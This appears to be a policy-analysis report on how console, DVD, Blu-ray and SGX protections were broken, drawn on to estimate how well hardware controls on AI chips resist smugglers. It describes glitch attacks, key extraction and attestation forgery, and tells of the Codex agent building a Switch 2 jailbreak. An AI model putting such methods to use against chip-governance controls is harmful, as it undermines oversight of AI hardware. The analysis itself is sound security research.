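Pirates attacked the disc drive because it was the weakest part of the console, and a secure processor gave little protection when it relied on information from an insecure drive. A location check for AI chips also depends on more than the chip, and a smuggler will attack whichever part is weakest.

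### The PlayStation 3 and the dispute over motive

Sony sold the early PS3 with a feature called OtherOS, which let any owner install the Linux operating system. A hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, but hobbyists could write and run their own programs without hacking the console. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer PS3 without OtherOS. In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz broke into the hypervisor of an older model, and in April Sony issued an update that removed OtherOS from older models too. Owners who refused the update lost the console's online features.

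In August 2010 an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let PlayStation 3 owners run homebrew and copied games. It emulated a USB hub with several devices attached, and used these fake devices to take over the console's operating system, but it did not break the hypervisor. Other hackers soon reverse engineered PSJailbreak and adapted the attack to run on gadgets that people already owned. Later that year fail0verflow did much deeper damage by revealing an error in how Sony had signed its software.

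Steil thought the PS3 had lasted so long because OtherOS had left hackers with little reason to attack it. When fail0verflow showed the table in December 2010, they filled in "4 years" for the PS3, added "hacked after it was closed", and changed the figure to 12 months, counting from the release of the slim model in September 2009 to PSJailbreak. By that count, the PS3 lasted no longer than the Xbox 360. Steil speculated that the PS3 would never have been hacked if Sony had left OtherOS alone.

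He also argued more broadly that hackers had broken nearly every device in the table to run Linux or homebrew, and that piracy was a side effect. He claimed that none of them had done it to play copied games, though the table lists piracy as the aim for the PlayStation 2.

Many readers thought this was absurd. One asked why teams would spend thousands of dollars on a hack and then sell modchips for $150 if their customers only wanted homebrew. He said some supposed Linux hacks contained code for getting past checks that exist only in commercial games, and that one of the first Xbox hacks had circulated among pirates before it was released as a Linux loader. He later admitted that he had written a hack for piracy himself and added restrictions on copied games to cover himself legally. Others pointed out that Steil had left out the Xbox 360's disc drive, which hackers attacked to play copied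 games before anybody ran homebrew on the console.

A commenter whom others called Felix, apparently the Xbox 360 hacker Felix Domke, defended Steil. He accepted that the drive hack was for piracy and suggested it might need its own row. But he said that individuals with no interest in business usually made the first break, and that companies then turned it into a product. He thought this was because finding a flaw takes luck, so nobody can buy a hack for a known price. He therefore doubted that anyone would invest before a system had proved hackable.

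The PS3 gives Steil some support. Pirates would have wanted free PS3 games from launch, but for more than three years nobody sold them a way to play any. Demand for piracy can't easily explain the timing of the hacks, because it hadn't changed, while Sony's treatment of hobbyists had. But OtherOS also helped the attackers. Hotz worked from Linux, where he could already run his own programs, and disturbed the console's memory connection while the hypervisor was taking back some memory. This left Linux with access to memory that the hypervisor then reused for its own tables. fail0verflow's timeline also includes an earlier exploit that used OtherOS to get at the PS3's graphics chip, so hackers hadn't left the console entirely alone while it allowed Linux.

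The 12-month figure is best read as how long the PS3 lasted once motivated people were working on it. Sony still had nearly four years without much piracy, but an AI chip's owner would be motivated from the start. Hobbyists would probably contribute less than they did for consoles, because few of them own a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars. A smuggler would therefore have to pay for research that console pirates got free. The uncertainty of that investment, which Domke points out, could discourage a small smuggler, but a government or a large company can pay a team that may find nothing.

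### Consoles after 2010

The later consoles lasted longer. For each one, this table counts to the first public break that gave people substantial control.

| Console | Year | Kind of break | Time | Did an update close it? | Hardware work for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DS | 2011 | Software flaw, used by a special cartridge | About 2½ years | Yes, but hackers found an unfixable boot ROM flaw in 2017 | None beyond the cartridge |
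| PlayStation Vita | 2011 | Software flaws, reached through the browser | About 4½ years | Yes | None |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | Software flaws, reached through the browser | About 2 years | Yes | None |
| Switch | 2017 | Boot ROM flaw | About 13 months | No, Nintendo could fix only new units | None on early units, a modchip on later ones |
| PlayStation 5 (PS5) | 2020 | Software flaws, reached through the browser | Just under 2 years | Yes, repeatedly | None |
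| Switch 2 | 2025 | Software flaw, reached through a programming app | About 16 months | Yes, after 19 days | None |

Four of the seven consoles in Steil's table were hacked within six months, while all six of these lasted more than a year, with a median of about two years. Microsoft's Xbox One lasted even longer, from 2013 until a researcher demonstrated a hardware attack in 2026, as Jacobs reports in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*. But some of the improvement comes from the choice of which milestone counts as a hack. Hackers found a minor flaw in the Switch 2 on the day it went on sale, according to Racinowska's *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*, so by the loosest definition it was hacked immediately.

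Most of these breaks were software flaws that the maker could fix with an update, a large change from the original Xbox. An update protects a console only if the owner installs it, but owners have a strong reason to, because new games and online play often require recent system software. An owner who wants to keep a jailbreak has to stay on the old version and give up the games and online play that require a newer one.

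The Wii gives some idea of how many owners hack their consoles. By the end of 2010, bushing and colleagues counted 73 million Wiis and about one million users of their Homebrew Channel, the main way to run homebrew on the console. That is only 1.4%, even though the Wii was easy to hack, but the figure leaves out people who only installed a chip to play copied games. Thirty million of the consoles had a flaw in their start-up software that Nintendo could not repair. A games company might tolerate piracy on this scale, but a single determined owner may hold thousands of AI chips.

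### The Nintendo Switch

The Switch runs on the Tegra X1, a chip that Nvidia designed and also sold for other products. The chip has a recovery mode that accepts instructions over USB, so that a factory or repair shop can revive a device that no longer starts. A flaw in how the boot ROM handled some USB messages let a connected computer make it copy too much data, which overwrote the boot ROM's working memory. This allowed an attacker to run code before the chip checked any signatures.

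In April 2018 several groups published attacks on the Nintendo Switch. One, described in fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, let owners install Linux on any Switch then on sale without modifying the console, and might also work on other devices with a Tegra X1. The group had hesitated to publish because pirates had used its earlier work. But the flaw was so obvious that several people had already found it independently, and fail0verflow feared that a team selling piracy modchips would act first. Because people had found the flaw before anyone published it, the 13 months in the table overstate how long the protection lasted.

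Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new units, and began doing so in mid-2018. Buyers learned to tell old and new units apart by serial number. The older consoles are still useful to hobbyists years later. LineageOS, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Android, supports the original "exploitable" Switch.

Modchips for the corrected units followed in 2020. They glitch the processor during start-up, much as the Xbox 360's modchips did, and someone has to solder them to very small contacts. Nintendo's fix therefore didn't restore its control, but it turned a free hack that needed only a cable into a paid job that many owners wouldn't attempt. A data centre could hire technicians to do such soldering full-time, and even at several hundred dollars a chip, the work would add only about 1% to the price of a $36,000 GPU.

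The Switch is also the case most directly connected to AI chips, because Nvidia made the mistake. Nvidia has designed many chips since, and one flaw from the 2010s is weak evidence about its present boot ROMs. But a control that depends on Nvidia's root of trust would still depend on boot ROM code, which Nvidia can't correct after manufacture.

### The PlayStation 5 in 2026

Throughout 2026, Sony kept releasing updates and hackers kept releasing exploits. At the end of 2025, a flaw in the PlayStation 4 version of *Star Wars: Racer Revenge* had seemed likely to lead to a jailbreak for recent PS5 software, and the price of second-hand copies shot up. The excitement faded some weeks later. The flaw let people run code inside the game but not outside it, and according to GamesRadar+'s *Breakthrough PS5 jailbreak that sent Star Wars*, Sony had blocked the next step of the attack in about 2023.

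In September a hacker known as Jordy found two flaws in how the PS5 manages memory and reported them to HackerOne, which pays rewards for such finds on behalf of companies. HackerOne refused to pay because other people had already reported the flaws. *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Jordy then announced that an exploit would soon be public. Rewards give hackers a reason to keep quiet while the maker prepares an update, but only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

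On 29 September the developer Nathan Fargo published Relapse, a jailbreak for PS5 software from version 7.00 to 13.60, as the-geek.ru's *Для PlayStation 5 вышел публичный джейлбрейк Relapse* reports. It exploits a flaw in the PS5's hidden web browser, then takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system. An earlier method could take 50 minutes or more, but the first users of Relapse jailbroke their consoles within seconds. Users have to run it again after every restart.

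Sony had closed the flaw on 16 September with version 14.00, nearly two weeks before Relapse came out, according to Bauer's *Neuer PS5-Jailbreak trifft selbst aktuelle Konsolen*. But version 13.60 had only come out in late July, so many owners still had it or an older one. Previous jailbreaks had often required consoles that nobody had updated for years. HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice* warned that Sony can ban both the account and the console of anyone who uses a jailbreak, and that *Grand Theft Auto VI* would need newer software than Relapse supports.

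The versions after 14.00 did not last long either. On 20 October, Antipov (2026) reported in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель* that hackers had broken the newest software less than three weeks after its release. Campbell (2026) was more cautious in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*. A video showed what looked like control of the kernel, but the hackers hadn't released their method and still lacked a way through the hypervisor, which they needed to extract protected game files. They were further along on older software. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) described reports of a new hypervisor exploit for version 13.60. Sony's next security fixes came in version 14.40, which Reed (2026) covered on 3 December in *Sony Ps5 Jailbreak Exploit News*.

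A reported leak of the PS5's boot ROM keys could be more serious, if it is true. Somebody published the supposed keys on 31 December 2025. *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked*, a post on the small blog The CyberSec Guru, calls them validated. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* relied on that post and added "assuming they are valid". Sony can't change keys that are fixed in the chip, so it could only put new ones in consoles it has yet to make.

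The effect of the leak would depend on what the keys do. If they decrypt the next stage of start-up software, hackers can read that software and search it for mistakes, as Tom's Hardware describes. But if the boot ROM also checks a signature, hackers still couldn't replace the software with their own, because the private key needed to sign it isn't in any console. IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* says that the keys verify every stage, which could be much worse, but adds that practical jailbreaks may take a while. Relapse, the main public jailbreak of the following year, used ordinary software flaws that Sony could fix, so the leak has not yet led to the unfixable break that the press predicted.

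### The Switch 2 and an AI system

The Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. In July 2026 a hacker called Gezine published an exploit that worked on every software version of both Switch models but was confined to a single app, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*. Nintendo's terms for the Switch 2 allow the company to permanently disable a modified console, which is the kind of kill switch that Nvidia says its chips should not have.

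On 22 October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid released a stronger jailbreak, developed with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Development took about two weeks, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026). Hajhamid connected a Switch and a Switch 2 to devices that let Codex press the buttons and see the screen. When a console crashed, a motorised light switch pressed its power button, so Codex could keep working unattended.

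Codex first attacked the console's built-in browser but did not get full control. *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip* (Harper, 2026) says the successful attack went through the browser, but Infobae's more detailed account says it went through SmileBASIC 4, a $25 app for writing simple programs. Codex found an arithmetic error in the app that allowed a program to read and write memory outside its own area. Gezine examined the result and judged it genuine.

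The jailbreak let people copy and modify games and run homebrew, but Hajhamid did not have full control of the kernel, and the jailbreak was lost when the console restarted (VICE's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods*). Nintendo removed SmileBASIC 4 from its shop. On 10 November it fixed the underlying flaw in version 23.5.0 (Doolan 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). The errors in SmileBASIC and at least one other game remain, but hackers can no longer use them to reach the system outside the game. A claim that somebody had broken the new version within days was false, according to NewsBreak's *Switch 2 Firmware 23.5.0 Has Apparently Been Hacked*.

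Nintendo restored its defences in 19 days, so the episode did it little lasting harm. The two weeks of work are more worrying for anyone predicting how long a control will last. How long each earlier hack in this record took depended on how many skilled people were willing to spend their evenings on attempts that mostly failed. Hajhamid is a skilled hacker, and one success doesn't show how often the method works. But if an AI system can make those repeated attempts, an attacker needs fewer experts, and a company with a data centre full of smuggled AI chips already has the computers to run many such systems at once.

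## Why did the Xbox One hold for twelve years?

The Xbox One came out in November 2013, and nobody publicly defeated its start-up protection until March 2026. By then its successor had been on sale for more than five years. Either Microsoft had built a console that was very hard to break, or the people who usually break consoles weren't motivated enough to break this one. Only the first would be encouraging for controls on AI chips, because smugglers would have plenty of motive to break them.

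### Chen's threat model

Tony Chen helped start Microsoft's online gaming service, moved to Xbox security in 2011 and worked on the Xbox One with its chip supplier, AMD, according to Microsoft's staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He explained the design publicly in 2019. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, notes on one of his talks by the firmware company 3mdeb, describes the console's owner as the threat, because an owner who hacked it could cheat online or play copied games.

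Chen assumed that the console's owner could connect anything to any pin of the main chip. The owner could replace the disc drive, hard disk, flash memory or working memory with a device that imitated it, so the chip could not trust any data from these parts. Hackers had already used altered disc drives against the Xbox 360. Chen treated only the inside of the main chip as safe, because its features were about 28 nanometres across and he judged that altering them would cost too much.

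Microsoft wanted any attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. A player has little reason to pay that much to avoid buying games. Harrison and colleagues note that Chen left attacks on the silicon itself out of the threat model because they cost more than several games.

The $600 target applies to the cost of hacking each console, so an attack that took a million dollars to discover but only $50 to repeat would fall far below it. Microsoft therefore had to prevent class breaks that were cheap to repeat, but it could ignore a method that needed an ion beam for every console. An AI chip worth $36,000, however, is worth 60 times as much as ten games, so even ion-beam work like Tarnovsky's might pay on every chip, though a modern GPU would probably cost much more to open.

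### Keys and compartments

The main chip contains a small second processor, the Platform Security Processor, which starts first and controls the rest of the start-up. It checks each stage of software, records a hash of it, and burns fuses to block older versions.

The security processor makes each key available only during the stage that needs it, then blocks access to it until the next restart. According to 3mdeb, only the boot ROM can use the global key, which helps decrypt games. A hacker who later takes over the operating system can't read that key, because no software running at that point has access to it.

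Games stay encrypted outside the chip. The chip decrypts a game from the disc or hard disk, then encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in working memory. Someone who recorded the data passing over the circuit board's connections, as Huang did with the original Xbox, would therefore get only encrypted data.

Microsoft also divided the running system into virtual machines, which are software compartments that behave like separate computers. One runs games, and another, SystemOS, runs apps. HostOS sits underneath and controls both. A hacker who takes over an app therefore has to break SystemOS and then HostOS to control the games. The core system files are read-only, and an update replaces them as a whole, so a restart normally removes a hacker's changes.

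Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) includes the abstract of the talk that finally announced a break. The abstract describes every software layer above the boot ROM as disposable. Microsoft could not replace the boot ROM, but it could replace a broken layer above it and change that layer's keys, so breaking one version did not help anybody decrypt the next. Pay-TV operators got a similar benefit from mailing out new cards, but Microsoft could do it with a download.

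### Collateral Damage

Hackers reached the app compartment more than once. Exploit Database includes an attack on a version of SystemOS from December 2016, which appears to go through the console's web browser.

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released a more powerful attack, Collateral Damage, for the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. The user installed Game Script, an app from Microsoft's store, and typed or pasted in a short program. The program exploited a flaw in the SystemOS kernel and gave the user full control of that virtual machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw, removed the app from the store and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research (2024), a hobbyist group's news page.

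Collateral Damage did not let people play pirated games. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports one developer's explanation that it wasn't a jailbreak. Microsoft already let owners run their own programs in SystemOS through an official developer mode, and the exploit opened the same compartment on a console in retail mode, leaving HostOS intact.

The hobbyists copied decrypted games out of the console by a related method. A doctored saved game for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* let them run code in the game compartment, and that code opened a second game's files and sent them to a PC. When an update stopped this, the group guessed that HostOS would no longer open two games at once. They found that *Vermintide 2* kept running after its own files were closed, so they had the code close those files before opening the other game's.

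This was a failure of the design, which was supposed to keep game files secret. One of Collateral Damage's two developers later wrote on a forum that neither had expected to be able to read decrypted games from there. But copying a game's files off an Xbox doesn't make them run on another Xbox. People on the same forum described using the copies on PCs instead, for example to play the console edition of *Minecraft*.

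### Bliss

Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, his attack on the boot ROM, at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse in March 2026. The boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of code. According to a summary of the talk in the Hacker News discussion *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, someone had to recover that code from electron microscope images of the chip, and it contained no exploitable bugs. Gaasedelen therefore had to make the processor malfunction.

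Microsoft had prepared for glitch attacks. As on the last Xbox 360s, it turned off the diagnostic signals and added random delays. The processor also confined parts of the start-up code to limited areas of memory, so that a glitch in one part would do less damage.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes in detail how Gaasedelen broke the console's security. He worked out what the boot ROM was doing by recording the chip's power use and other faint signs of activity, such as when it read its fuses. He then used these signs to time two brief drops in the supply voltage.

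The first glitch makes the processor skip the loop that sets up its memory protection, so the start-up code is no longer confined. The second comes while the processor is copying the header of the next software stage from flash memory. An attacker who owns the console can write anything to flash memory, but the processor normally checks a signature before running any of it. The glitch disrupts the end of the copying routine, so the processor jumps to an address taken from the attacker's data and runs code that the attacker has placed in the header. The first glitch is needed because memory protection would have blocked this code.

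Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in the same start-up about once in 10,000 attempts. If a restart takes two seconds, the attacker needs about five and a half hours on average. These figures apply only after he has found the right settings, and finding them took millions of attempts. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* gives a success rate of one in a million, which would mean about 23 days at the same speed. That figure may include the search for settings, but the two accounts conflict.

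Gaasedelen gains control before the boot ROM has derived its keys or checked any signature. He can then decrypt all the later software and run his own at every level, including the hypervisor. Microsoft can't fix this with an update, because the flaw is in the silicon. It could still try to keep hacked consoles off its online service, as one forum commenter pointed out, but hackers would try to disguise them.

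### Which consoles are affected

Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S and One X. Most accounts of what changed are second-hand. Hacker News commenters on the talk say the first chips already had some anti-glitch circuitry, but Microsoft had not finished debugging it and enabled it in later production. They also say later models split the security and reset functions between two cores. iGuides describes a revised design that checks the start-up twice. Gaasedelen apparently suspects that an attacker could use a glitch to turn off the newer protection too, but nobody has shown this publicly.

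If these accounts are right, Microsoft sold its first Xbox Ones with a defence it couldn't yet use, and those are the ones that were hacked. An AI chip company could easily do the same, because the first chips have to ship before its engineers have finished testing every security feature.

TechSpot mentions speculation that somebody will turn Bliss into a modchip, but none seems to have gone on sale by late October 2026. The method succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so unless somebody improved it, a modchip could keep the player waiting for hours at every start. Sellers would also risk prosecution under American copyright law, and the chip would work only on the oldest version of a discontinued console.

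### Good engineering or little interest?

Microsoft's developer mode gave hobbyists much of what they usually hack a console to get. An owner could register, switch the console to this mode and run homebrew, including emulators for older games. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) says that parts of the community therefore saw no need to hack the console. One forum commenter recalled a Microsoft engineer saying that the company offered the mode to separate hobbyists from pirates. If so, Microsoft had reached the same conclusion that Steil drew from the PlayStation 3's OtherOS feature.

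People were annoyed that developer mode gave programs less memory than commercial games got, that Microsoft asked for identification, and that owners couldn't enable the mode on a banned console. Microsoft also didn't open developer mode to ordinary owners until 2016, so it can't explain why the Xbox One's security held for its first two years, when hackers had as much reason to want homebrew on the console as on any other.

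The third explanation is that most Xbox One games also came out on PC, often in better versions, so pirates could copy those. One commenter could name only *Halo 5* and a few other games that pirates would gain by hacking the Xbox. This probably reduced the demand for a hack but didn't eliminate it. Someone with an Xbox and no gaming PC would still save money by playing copied games on the Xbox. Neither the PC versions nor developer mode would satisfy someone who wanted to cheat online or become famous for breaking an "unhackable" console. Gaasedelen's own interests were preservation and repair, according to KitGuru.

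People also tried to hack the Xbox One. According to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026), Gaasedelen said that the console had stayed unhacked for years despite researchers' attempts. One commenter insisted that the Xbox 360's hackers badly wanted to hack its successor and "were just outgunned". Both hackers and Microsoft have reason to prefer this explanation, but the published attacks on SystemOS show that at least some skilled people were working on the console long before Bliss.

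The PlayStation 4 came out in the same month as the Xbox One, also with an AMD processor and many of the same games. Kotaku (2026) says that people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016. But Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, listed it with the Xbox One as a console that nobody had cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years. He may have meant consoles with up-to-date software, since the PlayStation 4 jailbreaks of that time only worked on older versions.

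The PlayStation 4 was the more attractive target, because it outsold the Xbox One two to one, had more games that people couldn't play elsewhere, and had no developer mode for its owners. The Xbox One may therefore have lasted longer because hackers had less reason to attack it. But attacks also got much further on the PlayStation 4. Hackers went through its browser to the kernel, and no hypervisor stopped them from running copied games. On the Xbox One, even hackers who controlled the SystemOS kernel still had to break HostOS. This is good evidence that the Xbox One's compartments worked, however interested hackers were in breaking them.

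Microsoft's engineering is a weaker explanation for why the boot ROM held. Voltage glitching was already an old technique in 2013, and Gaasedelen seems to have needed patience and home-made instruments rather than any recent invention. A well-paid team might have found Bliss several years earlier. The boot ROM probably lasted twelve years both because Microsoft's design made the search long and unpleasant and because the weak market for a hacked Xbox One gave nobody a strong financial reason to pay for it.

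Better evidence would be a record of how many skilled people tried and failed to hack the Xbox One, and how long they spent on it. Hackers rarely publish their failures, though a console maker that pays people to report flaws would have some of this information. If the method had come out in 2016, it would have been informative to see whether anyone built a modchip for the 2013 model. In 2026, the lack of one mostly shows that few people want to hack an old console.

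A console with strong security, popular exclusive games and no developer mode would be a cleaner test. One commenter proposed the Switch 2 and predicted that it would reach 2035 without a crack. Its security processors reportedly run the same instructions on paired cores and stop if the results differ. If any jailbreak counts as a crack, Hajhamid's has already proved the prediction wrong, but it relied on software flaws that Nintendo could fix. Nobody has publicly broken the Switch 2's start-up protection, which is the part comparable to what Gaasedelen defeated on the Xbox One.

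## Why did DVD, Blu-ray and HDCP protection fail?

Microsoft controlled the whole design of the Xbox One. A film studio has much less control because it wants its discs to play on machines from hundreds of companies, and each machine has to hold a secret that unlocks the film. If any one of these secrets unlocks every disc, the protection is only as strong as the least secure player on sale. Attackers can choose which player to study, and they usually pick a PC program because they can pause it at any moment and search its memory.

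*DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) argued that no scheme of this kind could stay secure on a PC, however good its cipher. The player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the key and the decrypted film are both in the computer's memory. Programmers can disguise the code that handles them, but Schneier thought this would only delay attackers by a couple of weeks. He accepted that the scheme would work if tamperproof hardware both decrypted and displayed the film, but he called such hardware "largely a myth".

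### DVD and one careless player

DVD films went on sale in the United States in 1996, according to the judge's opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (Kaplan, 2000), a lawsuit by eight film studios. The studios had refused to release films on DVD without copy protection, and they got the Content Scramble System (CSS), which hundreds of companies licensed.

Each DVD has a disc key, which decrypts the keys for the film. The disc carries 409 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key, and a player uses its own key to decrypt one copy. In principle, the licensor could have revoked a leaked player key by leaving the copy encrypted with it off future discs.

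In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared online that decrypted DVDs and saved the films to a hard disk. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, told the U.S. District Court in New York in July 2000 that he and two others had written it. Sound & Vision's *Judge Says "No" to DVD Copy Control Association* reports that Johansen relied on keys that one licensee, Xing Technology, had left exposed. Johansen testified that he and another Linux user he met online had decided to find out how to make a DVD player for Linux. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, had earlier rejected that explanation when the defendants in the case offered it, partly because DeCSS also ran on Windows.

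Revoking Xing's keys would have achieved little, because CSS was too weak for anyone to need them. A CSS key has 40 bits, a length chosen to satisfy American export rules, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed that an attacker needed to try only a tiny fraction of these. CSS uses 16 bits of the key to start one generator of pseudo-random numbers and the other 24 bits to start a second, then adds their outputs. An attacker who knows six bytes of the sum needs at most 65,536 guesses, one for each possible value of the 16 bits. For each guess, the attacker subtracts the first generator's output from the sum, works out the second generator's state from the first three bytes, and checks the guess against the other three.

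The disc also carries a check value that players use to confirm they have the right disc key. Stevenson could work backwards from this value to the disc key without any player key, in about 34 million steps, which took an ordinary 1999 PC under 18 seconds.

The film industry's lawyers got many websites to remove DeCSS. But after a California judge refused to issue a temporary order against it in December 1999, hackers spread it more widely, and one offered DVDs as prizes for distributing the most copies.

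### A key tree for Blu-ray

The next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), arrived in 2006 with Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD. It used AES encryption, so attackers could no longer find a key by trying every possible key. It also let the licensing body, AACS LA, revoke a single player without disabling the others.

The simplest way to do this would be to give each player its own key and put a separately encrypted copy of the film's key on the disc for every player still allowed. With millions of players, those copies would take up far too much space. AACS uses a tree instead, as Finney (2007) explained to a cryptography mailing list in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*.

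Suppose there are only eight players. The tree splits them into a left half (players 1 to 4) and a right half (5 to 8), then into pairs, then into single players. Every branch has a key, and anyone with a branch's key can calculate the keys to the smaller branches inside it, but not the keys to the larger branches that contain it. Player 3 receives the keys to the right half, the pair 1–2, and player 4. From these it can calculate the key to every single player's branch except its own. To revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the film's key with the key to player 3's branch. The other seven players can calculate that key and play the disc, but player 3 can't.

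Revoking players 3 and 6 together is harder. If the disc carried one copy of the film's key locked with the key that only player 3 lacks, and another locked with the key that only player 6 lacks, each revoked player could open the copy meant to exclude the other. So each half of the tree, and each pair, also has its own independent set of keys for its members. The disc then carries one copy of the film's key for the left half except 3 and one for the right half except 6.

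A player in this small tree stores six keys, but a real one has to store 253, enough for a tree of about 4.2 million players. The space needed on the disc depends on how many players AACS LA has revoked and hardly at all on how many exist. Eckersley, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said at a 2007 conference of the German hackers' association CCC that revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 copies of the key, and about 1.25*r* on average.

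### The leaks of 2006 and 2007

At the end of 2006 a hacker called muslix64 showed how to get the keys of individual films out of player software, but somebody had to repeat the process for every film. In February 2007 another hacker, arnezami, found a key in an HD DVD player program that could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market, according to CITP Blog, which is run by a technology policy centre at Princeton.

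The number was so powerful because it was a key that every player could calculate. At launch no player needed revoking, so AACS LA "revoked" a place in the tree that no player occupied and encrypted the early discs with the resulting key, called a processing key. An attacker therefore had to extract the key from only one player. To decrypt a film, he also needed an identification number from the disc, which drives did not normally give out, but hackers had ways of getting it.

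AACS LA demanded that websites remove the processing key. Users of the news site Digg kept posting it, and Digg eventually sided with them and posted it too, according to Freedom to Tinker. Finney thought the legal campaign was out of proportion, because AACS LA was about to change the key for new discs anyway.

The licensing body for AACS, the encryption used on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, couldn't simply revoke the software players that had leaked keys, because honest users would have been unable to watch new films. In April 2007 it announced free updates with new keys. CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that the player makers also had to restructure their software, or attackers could repeat the same analysis. The restructuring had taken several months, and studios had reportedly postponed some discs. The blog's guess was that attackers would have the new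 keys within about three weeks.

Hackers took about six weeks to get the new key, but they still had it before the films it was meant to protect went on sale. On 17 May, Farber (2007), in *Latest AACS revision defeated a week before release*, passed on a report that hackers already had the key for discs due the following week. Customers had to install the update before the discs went on sale, which gave the hackers a head start.

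To revoke a player, AACS LA also has to know which one leaked. A processing key doesn't identify the player, because many players can calculate the same key. In 2007 AACS LA knew the source because the hackers had discussed their work openly, but Finney warned that a key taken quietly from a hardware player could leave it unsure what to revoke. One reader of the CITP post suggested that someone with a player's keys should keep them secret and run a server that unlocks individual films, waiting a month or two after each release so that the studios would have less reason to pursue the operator.

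AACS had a defence against this. A film could contain several versions of certain moments, for example with slightly different camera angles, and different players would decrypt different versions. The versions in a pirated copy would then identify the player used to make it. Eckersley thought this would probably work against a few attackers who pooled their players, but perhaps not against a large group.

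Hackers also altered the software of the HD DVD drive sold for the Xbox 360. A disc drive is supposed to keep a list of revoked players and refuse to work with them, but an altered drive can ignore the list. The key tree is a better design because a revoked player doesn't have the information to decrypt the disc, even if the drive has been altered.

By the end of 2007 SlySoft, a company in Antigua, was selling a regularly updated copying program. Eckersley said the company was breaking new keys faster than AACS LA could change them. *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a 2023 CCC talk, says later keys came from software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware.

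Some Blu-ray discs added a second layer of protection, BD+, designed by Cryptography Research, the company that had discovered differential power analysis. Every Blu-ray player could run small programs stored on the disc. These programs checked the player for signs of tampering and repaired video that the studio had deliberately scrambled. A studio could put a new program on each disc, much as Sky had sent new commands to its cards by satellite. The first BD+ discs came out in autumn 2007, and SlySoft announced in March 2008 that it could copy them. Later versions of BD+ delayed SlySoft again, but only by months.

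### 4K discs and Intel's SGX

According to the same talk, AACS 2 arrived with 4K Blu-ray in 2015. AACS LA kept the specification secret this time. It also tried to solve the problem Schneier described in 1999, that a PC's owner can watch everything the player program does.

On PCs, the protection for 4K discs relied on Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel processors. SGX runs a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't inspect. The only licensed software for playing 4K discs was CyberLink's PowerDVD, which came without the AACS 2 keys. When a user first played a disc, CyberLink's server sent the keys only after the enclave had proved, through attestation, that it was running genuine code on a genuine Intel chip.

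Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *SGX.Fail*, got the keys without breaking AACS 2 itself. They extracted the attestation key from a processor with an old, published flaw and wrote a short script that used it to sign false statements. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading program outside SGX, where they could watch it. The server accepted the false statements and sent the keys, which the researchers used to play an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux computer that had no SGX.

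Intel had a fix for the flaw, and the attestation showed CyberLink's server that this chip didn't have it. CyberLink accepted such chips anyway, because requiring the fix would have turned away many paying customers. The fix had to come through motherboard makers. Among the six that van Schaik and colleagues studied, the median maker took 52 days to update half its products, and Lenovo took 125. Each owner then had to install the update, usually by hand.

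CyberLink also encrypted the AACS 2 code in one file but mistakenly shipped an almost identical, unprotected copy in another, apparently left over from debugging.

The researchers found a similar problem at Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions. Every participating computer keeps the same master secret in an SGX enclave. The researchers joined with one server and extracted the secret through a flaw published in August 2022. At that time Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trustworthy, and Intel had planned to keep that rating for up to seven months. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions, but they could have read everyone's, including past ones. Secret Network could stop vulnerable machines from joining and plan a new secret, but it couldn't make the old transactions private again.

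Van Schaik and colleagues considered AACS 2 itself well designed and blamed its failure on its reliance on SGX. Attestation by AI chips could fail in the same way.

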